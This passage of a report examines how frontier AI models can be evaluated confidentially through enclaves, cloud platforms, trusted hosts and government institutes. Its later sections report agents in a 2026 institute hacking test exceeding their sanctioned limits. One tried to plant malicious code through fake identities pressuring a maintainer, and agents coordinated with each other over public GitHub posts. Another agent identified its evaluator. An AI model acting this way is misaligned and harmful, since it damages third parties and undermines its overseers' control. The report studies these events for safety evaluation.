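4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its prompts and test code. Either can hide parts of its code.
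5. Each party reviews the visible part of the other's code, along with evidence that the hidden part calls only approved functions, and then approves the run.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed in advance.

AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the answers itself, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only about the method. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

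AVERI's staff graded the answers, so the attestation could at most show how Gemini produced them, not whether AVERI marked them fairly. Google could not see the prompts, so it had to trust AVERI's judgement. Automatic scoring inside the enclave would remove this problem for multiple-choice questions, but a human often needs to judge harmful free-text answers.

### How the parties can hide their code

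The approved list lets a developer hide the trade secrets in its code from the evaluator. Trask and colleagues explain that this works because even a secret program consists of ordinary steps. A passage of model code might multiply two tables of numbers, add a third and apply a standard function to the total. Public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX contain all of these operations, and the secret is which ones the developer uses and in what order.

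The developer can therefore black out the passage, and an OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks which functions the hidden code calls. The tool allows the code to add two tables of numbers, but not to open a network connection or write data where something else would send it out.

This check does not cover the result, which has to leave the enclave. Hidden model code could disguise a prompt inside an answer, but this is harmless if only the evaluator receives the answers, as in AVERI's test. Hidden code from the evaluator is more dangerous, because it could copy parts of the weights into the result the evaluator receives. Trask and colleagues say the evaluator's approved list must also exclude functions that would leak the developer's intellectual property. But simple arithmetic is enough to copy numbers, so a developer would also want to limit the size of the result. The Attestable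 Audits protocol does this by releasing only one overall result.

### What the evaluators still took on trust

Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have been too large an engineering task for the project, so some of Google's proprietary functions remained. As a result, Trask and colleagues write, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. This was the pilot's most serious gap, because code that nobody outside Google had checked could read the prompts and might copy them out.

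This gap was harder to detect for two reasons. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system, although an outside party had validated the build process, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so it controlled the building where an attacker would need to install an interposer.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Google had no routine way to see the prompts and would have had to cheat to do so. This is an improvement on an ordinary API and was probably enough for AVERI's purposes. But Isaac and colleagues also recommend the method for highly sensitive tests by government bodies, and a government with classified questions about weapons should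 want the gaps closed first.

The published procedure also has no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those that serve Google's customers. The evaluators could confirm that the enclave ran the software they had approved, but they relied on Google's word that the model inside was the one offered to the public. Every organisation that took part contributed authors to the technical report, so no independent party has checked how well the protections worked.

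### Why larger and deeper tests will be harder

Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review" rather than the extra computing. They give no figures for the time this took in 2026, but the finding fits the 2024 timings. Their long-term goal is a check as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. Better software could shorten the code review but would do less for the legal agreements, because the parties still have to decide what the evaluator may ask and who sees the answers. An enclave also cannot make a reluctant developer enter an agreement, only enforce one already made. Beers and Toner pointed out in 2025 that OpenMined's process had until then always let the model's owner refuse a proposed study.

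Larger models would add technical problems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 GPUs like the one in the pilot, before counting the memory it uses while running. Each GPU would have to attest to its state, and the machines would have to encrypt the traffic between them. Encryption does not hide the timing of that traffic, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn could reveal proprietary details of the model.

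*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that extending confidential computing from one chip to several might not be too difficult. It expresses less confidence that existing designs would withstand determined attackers, and says new chips might be necessary. Nvidia has since made progress on covering several chips by extending its confidential mode to protect the fast links between GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to run evaluations on clusters of many machines.

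They also speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models during cybersecurity tests. They suggest that if a model tampered with its test software or its own weights, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the measurements they describe happen as each layer of software loads, so catching a later change would require the enclave to keep measuring itself as it runs.

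The pilot gave its evaluators only black-box access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave in which evaluators could also study a model's internal computations, through a standard interface that does not reveal the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away. According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

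Such access would also take more computing. A processor normally has the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations for each token, so the two seldom need to communicate. A tool that copies out a model's activations can prevent this and force the processor to send instructions one by one across the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported that the enclave added about 11 percent to the running time of an ordinary test and 38 percent with such a tool attached. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, so it has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. They think a redesigned tool could avoid some of the increase by interrupting the recorded sequence only at the layers under study, but they leave this as future work.

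## What a trusted host is and which private bodies act as one

Google's pilot needed an enclave because Google owned both the model and the machines. If an outside organisation had run the machines, Google could have sent it the weights and AVERI could have sent it the prompts, without any attestation. Both would have depended on that organisation's honesty and security.

### What separates a trusted host from similar bodies

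A trusted host runs the model during an evaluation and is neither the developer nor the evaluator. It can read or alter what it runs, and both sides rely on it not to misuse that power. In the pathogen example, the company would send the host its weights, the institute would send its questions, and the host would report the score. The host could also copy the weights, keep the questions or change the score, and neither side would have technical evidence that it hadn't.

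Auditors, certifiers and escrow agents do different work from a trusted host. An auditor examines a model or a company and reports a judgement, so it is one of the parties whose secrets the host protects. A certifier confirms that a product meets a standard, sometimes from documents alone. An escrow agent stores an asset, such as source code, and releases it under agreed conditions, but doesn't run it. A developer that promises not to store an evaluator's prompts runs the model, but it has an interest in the score and is not a third party.

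Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side what that side needs to know. For example, it could assure the developer that the institute stayed within the agreed bounds without revealing the questions. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and somebody would have to make sure the intermediary was trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would also need to run the machines itself, because if it only watched a test on the developer's machines, it would see only what the developer's software displayed.

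### The perfectly honest third party in cryptography

Cryptographers judge real protocols by comparing them with an imaginary trusted host. Suppose the institute has t questions, x₁ to x_t, and the developer has weights w. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model answers question xᵢ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Both sides want to know the accuracy, (z₁ + … + z_t) / t, and neither wants to reveal anything else.

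In the ideal world, the developer and the institute give their inputs to a perfectly honest party, which computes the accuracy, announces it and forgets the rest. In the real world no such party exists, so they exchange messages according to a protocol. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker A on the real protocol, there is an attacker S in the ideal world whose output nobody can practically distinguish from A's. S sees only its own side's input and the announced result, so A can learn nothing from the messages that it couldn't have worked out from those two things.

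Even the ideal party in this standard accepts whatever weights the developer submits. If the developer submits a more cautious model than the one it sells, the ideal party will produce accurate scores for the submitted model, not the one on sale. It will also run a badly designed test as written. A perfectly honest host therefore provides weight secrecy, test secrecy and faithful execution. It provides model identity only if it can compare the submitted weights with the deployed ones, and it cannot provide adequate scope.

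### Szabo's objection to trusted third parties

Real hosts have employees, owners and networks that can fail. Because of such weaknesses, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001) that a designer who assumes a trusted third party only moves the problem to whoever has to make that party trustworthy. He endorsed a proposal to replace the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". In those terms, the institute and the developer are both vulnerable to the host, which could read the institute's questions and copy the developer's weights.

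Szabo's main evidence was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and other users of encryption. The best-known one, Verisign, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost a few dollars per user. He attributed the high cost of such institutions mainly to staff, because background checks, supervision and audits don't get cheaper the way software does. He also pointed out that a breach of privacy is often irreversible, which is also true of a leak of model weights.

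The technical substitutes he recommended include multi-party computation and remote attestation of servers. He conceded that users of attestation still rely on the hardware's manufacturer, but he thought this was an improvement because the manufacturer doesn't operate the server. That separation is weaker when one company has several roles, as Google does.

The objection is strongest against a new institution. Szabo accepted that established intermediaries such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, are valuable, but he thought they could rarely adapt to very different work, and that designing a new institution usually costs more than designing a new protocol. The Gemini pilot suggests that this comparison is too favorable to technology, because the pilot's main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, which an enclave did not remove. Szabo's own reasoning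 also implies that every protocol leaves its users vulnerable to someone, so the institute has to choose whom to be vulnerable to, and how badly.

### What each method costs in computing

Computing costs give little reason to choose a trusted host over an enclave. *TRUCE*, which Microsoft Research India published in 2024, ran the same tests in both ways and with multi-party computation. One test used Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 5,153 items from a public language benchmark:

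| Method | Seconds per item | Total time | Total data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted host | 0.05298 | 4 min 33 s | 25.53 GB |
| Enclave | 0.05354 | 4 min 36 s | 25.53 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.269 | 17 h 34 min | 198,996.58 GB |

The researchers extrapolated the total times from the mean of only ten samples of 100 tokens. On these figures, the enclave is about 1 percent slower than the trusted host (0.05354 / 0.05298), and multi-party computation takes about 232 times as long as the trusted host (12.269 / 0.05298).

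The difference in data is larger still, with multi-party computation transferring nearly 7,800 times as much. The host and the enclave each receive the model and the questions once. In multi-party computation, the developer's machine and the institute's machine exchange messages throughout, and each item needs about 38.6 GB (198,996.58 / 5,153), or 1.5 times the initial transfer of the whole model. The test machines shared a fast connection of 24 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, the messages could take up to 18 days.

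The method also required both sides to know the model's architecture, and it did not eliminate third parties. For every evaluation, including those that use multi-party computation, the TRUCE platform issues a temporary certificate that identifies the participants to each other, so it acts as a certificate authority of the kind Szabo complained about.

Enclaves lose more speed in newer measurements on larger models and faster chips, 13 to 25 percent in Phala's compared with 1 percent in TRUCE's. But even a 25 percent loss would lengthen the trusted host's run from about four and a half minutes to about six. A better reason than speed to prefer a host is that it can use ordinary software, without the code review and approved lists that slowed the enclave trials. Its staff could also grade free-text answers that neither side wants the other to grade.

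### Four private candidates

These are the main private arrangements, with the parties that have the technical power to breach each guarantee:

| Arrangement | Who could see the weights | Who could see the tests | Who could alter the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform that serves the model | The developer and the platform | The platform | The platform |
| Academic host of open models | Anyone | The host | The host |
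| Secure room at the developer's premises | The developer, and the evaluator if allowed | The developer | The developer |
| Escrow firm that only stores the model | The developer, and the firm unless the weights are encrypted | No test takes place | No test takes place |

Cloud platforms already do much of a trusted host's job. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, each developer has a "Model Deployment Account" in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running it into the account. The developer cannot enter the account or see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

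The institute could open an ordinary AWS account and ask its questions without the developer seeing them or knowing that a test was taking place, so the developer could not switch models for the test. The institute would also get the same model as other Bedrock customers, unless AWS treated its account differently. But it could test only the version on sale, and only through prompts and answers. To test an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, it would need the developer to deliver that version to AWS.

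AWS says it has restricted its own access too. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS employee or system can log in to the machines behind its rented servers or read the servers' memory. The security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about this system in 2023, according to slides from AWS (2026). AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* adds that the parts of Bedrock's newer engine that handle weights and prompts produce signed attestations. Since September 2025, customers who rent their own AWS servers have been able to check attestations themselves. Before that, AWS (2025) acknowledges, customers could configure a server to shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a given server was configured that way.

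However, a system that nobody can log in to can still save copies for people to read.

### How Bedrock's terms changed in 2026

An early version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that no human reviewed prompts or outputs, and that Bedrock neither stored them nor shared them with model developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's 30-day retention condition for Claude Fable 5 began to apply on Bedrock as well. To use the model there, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic and allow human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data for all earlier models had stayed inside AWS. The security analysts at Securosis argued in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had been a broker and now just passed data through.

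That criticism was fair in June but no longer applies. AWS's *Data retention* page now says that Bedrock does not share customers' content with developers. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. A later version of the AWS abuse-detection page specifies that staff may review traffic flagged by an automated classifier. It also says that AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and keeps it for automated checks.

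These terms are particularly awkward for safety evaluators. A misuse classifier should flag questions about pathogens or cyberattacks, so the institute's most sensitive questions are the most likely to reach a human reader. The institute can ask for an exemption, and customers who qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero retention until December 31, 2026. But AWS decides on exemptions account by account "in coordination with the model provider", so asking for one might reveal to the developer that the institute was preparing a test.

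The institute can at least avoid an accidental leak by setting its account to zero retention, which makes Bedrock block any request to a model that requires retention. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, allow everyone zero retention, and for these AWS keeps nothing whatever the setting. An evaluator that accepted the June terms should also change its old setting, because that setting still lets AWS share data with the developer, though AWS doesn't currently do so.

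Bedrock therefore protects tests from the developer better than the developer's own API does, but it exposes some of them to AWS. The protection also depends on terms that changed twice within months, both times for reasons unrelated to evaluation. AWS also has commercial interests in the outcome, since Amazon has invested in Anthropic and builds its own models.

### Academic hosts, secure rooms and escrow firms

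The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project led from Northeastern University in the United States, offers deeper access than a commercial platform. It runs large open models for researchers who lack the hardware. A researcher writes code that reads or changes a model's activations, and a software library called NNsight converts the code into operations and sends them to the project's servers. The servers carry out these operations while the model runs and return the values the researcher asked to save.

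The same design could let evaluators study a closed model without holding its weights. The host would still see their prompts and code and could alter the results. Only the developer and the host could repeat the experiment to check those results, whereas anyone with enough hardware can repeat an experiment on an open model. The host would also have to limit what evaluators save, so that nobody could copy the weights.

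A secure room on the developer's premises gives the evaluator deep, supervised access to the model without letting them take the weights away. But the developer still runs the machines, so it can see the tests and could alter the results. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of several proposals for deeper access, which keep the model on the developer's servers and so protect only the developer. A neutral firm could instead run the room, supply the machines and erase them afterwards, which would make it a trusted host with all of a host's duties.

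Escrow firms already hold companies' source code in case a supplier fails, and they could also help with checking a model's identity. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy of the tested weights and keep the key. An auditor who later doubted that customers were getting the same model could ask the developer to unlock the deposit for comparison. To run the tests as well, the firm would need racks of GPUs and staff who could operate a frontier model, neither of which it needs to store files. Older AWS documentation called the developers' Bedrock accounts "escrow" accounts, according to an answer on an AWS forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, but the name was misleading because Bedrock runs the models.

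### What a second copy of the weights adds

A new host gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5 percent chance of stealing them from a less experienced host. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a weak host can more than double the risk of theft.

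The added risk depends on how long the copy exists. If the host's 5 percent risk were spread evenly over the year, a two-week evaluation would carry a risk of about 0.2 percent. This assumes that the host deletes the weights afterwards, which the developer usually cannot check. A host that already serves the model to customers adds no new copy, which is a strong practical argument for using existing cloud platforms.

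Cloud platforms are already part of the security risk. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to protect its models against corporate espionage teams, among others, and Habryka thought an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. A colleague added that the policy did not cover this kind of theft because it excluded "sophisticated insiders".

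Habryka and his opponent then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka estimated that the group would number perhaps 50 to 100 people without cloud staff and 2,000 to 3,000 with them. His opponent doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Both thought such a theft unlikely, and Habryka guessed a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year. His main point, that a promise about weight security has to cover the host's people as well as the developer's, holds for any trusted host.

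### The security level a host would need

The usual scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024) based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
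|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public.

A host should at least match the developer's security level, because a thief will choose the easier target. If the developer meets SL3 and the host only SL2, a crime syndicate will attack the host. Exceeding the developer's level does little to protect the weights, since the developer's own copy remains exposed. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.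 On that estimate, a host at SL3 would not weaken most developers' protection, although neither the host nor the developers would be secure enough for a model that a capable state badly wanted to steal.

A specialised evaluation host can isolate a model more strictly than a commercial platform can. RAND assumes that frontier models must be constantly available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them, but an evaluation host has no customers who need that access. The answers to TRUCE's 5,153 items, at 100 tokens each, would total roughly 2 megabytes of text. The host could therefore limit everything leaving its machines to 100 megabytes a day, and a thief would need about 27 years to copy one terabyte of weights through that connection. RAND likewise recommends interfaces that let people use weights without being able to copy them freely. The daily limit would not stop an employee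 from carrying out a disk, so the host would still need guards, searches and staff vetting.

It would be harder to contain what the host's staff learn, because erasing the machines after a test does not remove that knowledge. To run a model efficiently, staff may need to see its architecture and the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can pass some of it on.

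### Leaks through contractors and suppliers

Few leaks through bodies resembling a trusted host are on public record. Among the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collected, Meta's LLaMA, in 2023, is the only model whose weights reached the internet because it was shared with outsiders. Meta had set no technical limits on what recipients could do with their copies, so the leak shows the risk of distributing copies more than the risk of hosting.

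Their cases from 2025 concern other kinds of outside access. In July, Business Insider reported that a contractor working on Anthropic's models had left a folder open to anyone. It contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, and there was no evidence of malicious use. In August, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, which they searched for passwords and cloud keys. Neither case involved an evaluation or exposed a model's weights, but a host could also leave a folder open or give a supplier too much access.

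This short list is weak evidence of safety. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose little about such incidents, and few outside bodies have ever held a frontier model's weights. Their ratings for access to computing infrastructure suggest that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose would be bigger problems for a host than model theft. They rate the first two risks as high, because infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke, and the risk of model theft as medium. Their remedies include credentials that expire automatically, logs of every session, vetted staff and a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards.

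## Government institutes as hosts and testers

Governments already have vetted staff, guarded buildings and networks with no link to the internet, so a state body is an obvious candidate for a trusted host. However, the two best-known government institutes have mostly tested models whose weights stay with the developers. The clearest case of a state holding a closed model's weights is an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which wanted the model for research.

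### What access the UK and US institutes have had

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the British institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

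In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute (AISI) said evaluators should get a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and an API for fine-tuning. It said they should also talk regularly with the company's own testers and see its internal results. AISI wanted "non-logging guarantees" to protect its tests. These requests imply that the developer runs the model. An institute that ran the model itself could fine-tune it without the developer's API, and the developer would have no logs of the tests.

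The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since received much of this. In September 2025 it reported in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Two months later it published tests of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5. In December 2025 Google DeepMind promised in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* to share "proprietary models, data and ideas" (Isaac and Larter, 2025). By July 2026 AISI was attacking companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and could turn off some developers' filters against hacking.

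This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets, but none of these accounts describes developers handing over model weights. CAISI has published less about its access, although it worked with AISI on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

Testing an AI agent can use both the government's machines and the developer's. An agent consists of a model, which decides what to do, and a computer, which runs the model's commands. AISI runs the commands on its own systems, but this does little to keep the test secret if the model runs on the developer's machines, as the request for non-logging guarantees suggests. The model has to receive the task, the files the agent reads and the results of each command, so all of these pass through the developer's machines.

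An agent can also find out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its countermeasures, an open-source agent isolated on its research platform had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A developer that kept logs of such a session could learn the same things.

AISI protects developers' secrets mainly by limiting who knows them. It divides its staff into groups with named members and gives each group only the information it needs. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test. It also hires people to try to break into its systems. These precautions are sensible for an evaluator with confidential access, but a host that held a model's weights would need far stronger ones.

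### How OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install it. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, according to a Vox article that van der Weij quotes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that the model was o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. By then Venado was on a classified network.

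The model was installed for national security research. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that moving the model to a classified network gave it access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. Researchers at Los Alamos share the machine with two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to the Albuquerque Journal, OpenAI said up to 15,000 scientists would be able to use its models there.

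Being able to use a model doesn't mean being able to copy it, and it is unclear who could read the weight files. Venado's administrators probably could, unless OpenAI encrypted the files in a way that prevented it. OpenAI's staff would have had trouble supervising the administrators from outside a classified network.

Los Alamos was both the host and the user of the model, not a third party between a developer and an evaluator. Even so, the case shows that a leading developer will give its weights to a state if the developer likes the terms. Such an arrangement also easily protects tests, because scientists who can ask the model about weapons data without OpenAI seeing their questions could run a secret set of test questions in the same way.

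The laboratory would still have relied on OpenAI's word that the briefcases held the same model that was on sale. Each hand delivery also provides only one version of a model. An institute that wanted to test every new model before release would need at least one delivery per model, and probably several, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before they release it.

### What a state can offer that a company cannot

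A state host can require security clearances, and the law can punish its staff for leaks. The threat of prison deters careless or greedy employees more than it deters foreign spies. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, punishable by up to a year in prison. The penalties for leaking classified information are heavier, but a company's weights do not become classified just because a government holds them.

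Classified tests are a stronger reason to use a state host. AISI says working out how an AI system could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific methods and the people who might use them. If the pathogen questions in the running example drew on intelligence reports, the institute could not send them through a company's API in the ordinary way. A state host could run the model in a building already cleared to hold the questions.

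Unlike Amazon, AISI and CAISI don't sell AI models, so neither gains commercially if a particular company scores badly. But a government that holds a model with no safeguards could use it for hacking or weapons work, and Venado is for weapons research. Governments are also customers, and they quarrel with suppliers. Vox mentions a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. A developer might reasonably trust a civilian institute with its weights but not a defence ministry, and it would then need assurance that the institute would not pass them to the ministry.

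### Early access and export controls in 2026

Both institutes began with voluntary access. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

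On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government had also begun to dictate which companies could use new models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approved releases.

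These events make it harder to regard the US government as a neutral host. Developers would be giving early access to a government that had just forced one of them to take models off the market. Early access might still benefit a developer if it prevented a sudden order later, but its participation would hardly be voluntary if it feared the consequences of refusing.

Outsiders also have little basis for judging the American tests. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not disclose how the testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy may be necessary for the test questions, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who receives a model, how long they keep it and what they may do with it.

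### How AISI lost access for 17 days

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It also says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The European Commission does have such powers.

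In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

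The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short for a research programme, but AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks, so the interruption could rule out a whole test before a model's release.

The UK was about as well placed as any foreign government to avoid this. A few weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, a commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, describing its partnership with the US government as "very robust". In practice, the partnership depended on decisions in Washington that AISI could not appeal.

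Better technology would not have solved this problem, because the White House wanted US agencies to test each new model first, however secure the British tests might be. An enclave in London would have had to wait too. The earlier export-control order would have been a bigger obstacle for a British host. According to Stan's account of a Bloomberg report, it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so a host staffed by British citizens presumably could not have received the weights.

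### Whether other countries would trust a state host

A result from a government host convinces only those who trust that government. According to CEPA's commentary, the US has run a classified testing process since June 2026, and governments around the world don't want to depend on classified American assessments. If such a test found a model safe, a French or Indian official could not check the questions, the answers or which version of the model was tested, so the result might be little more convincing to them than the developer's own assurance.

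AISI does better on this point because it publishes many of its results and its testing software, which institutes in several other countries use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK can act as an honest broker because it isn't an AI superpower. Their argument is plausible for research and standards but less so for hosting, because the four companies on CEPA's list are American or American-owned, and the US government has shown it can interrupt their cooperation.

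There is also little evidence that developers elsewhere would send closed models to AISI in London. AISI has tested Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but these are open-weight models that anyone can download. A Chinese company would have obvious reasons to prefer China's own institute. A state host therefore works best when the developer, the evaluator and the main readers of the result all trust the same government.

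### Limited staff and computing power

AISI pays less than private companies, yet it has recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Hosting would add different work, requiring engineers who can run frontier models efficiently on large groups of GPUs, as well as guards and security staff to protect the weights at all hours.

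A state host with too few GPUs might also conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A host short of GPUs would have to keep that limit low. It could run fewer tests with more computing for each, but its evaluation would then be narrower. Los Alamos's Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025, but thousands of scientists shared it.

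### One target for spies

A state host would hold several things that foreign intelligence services want. If all four companies with AISI agreements gave it their weights, a single break-in could expose four models, and might also expose the classified tests. AISI notes that evaluators hold sensitive information about how to bring out harmful abilities and remove safeguards, and that their work may produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received.

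Keeping the weights on an isolated network, as Los Alamos does, makes remote theft much harder. This works well for a fixed set of pathogen questions, because they need no outside connection. Tests of hacking ability are harder to run this way, because evaluators want to reproduce what real attackers can do, and real attackers use the internet. But an open connection can go wrong, as it did for AISI in July 2026.

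### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by setting agents the task of breaking into them. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations that AISI had not sanctioned. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives figures that work out as follows:

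| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about one in five) went wrong, but the actions were not independent, since most came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

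Some of the causes were AISI's own mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but AISI did not notice them until July 28, when its general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this incident and a separate one to both the model's behaviour and a failure of operational security.

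AISI reported no theft of weights, and none of the agents tried to break out of their isolated environment into AISI's other systems, so the incident is weak evidence about how well AISI would protect weights in its care. But it shows that a state body with good staff and government security advice can miss activity on its own network for up to three days. Thieves could copy a great deal of data in that time unless the host limited how much could leave.

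The incident also shows that a model can leak information about a test. One agent posted public messages on the software platform GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An enclave would not have stopped this if the approved software had included an open internet connection.

### AISI's security changes

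AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most of its testing, in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on computer security, had helped with the work. AISI said it had made three changes:

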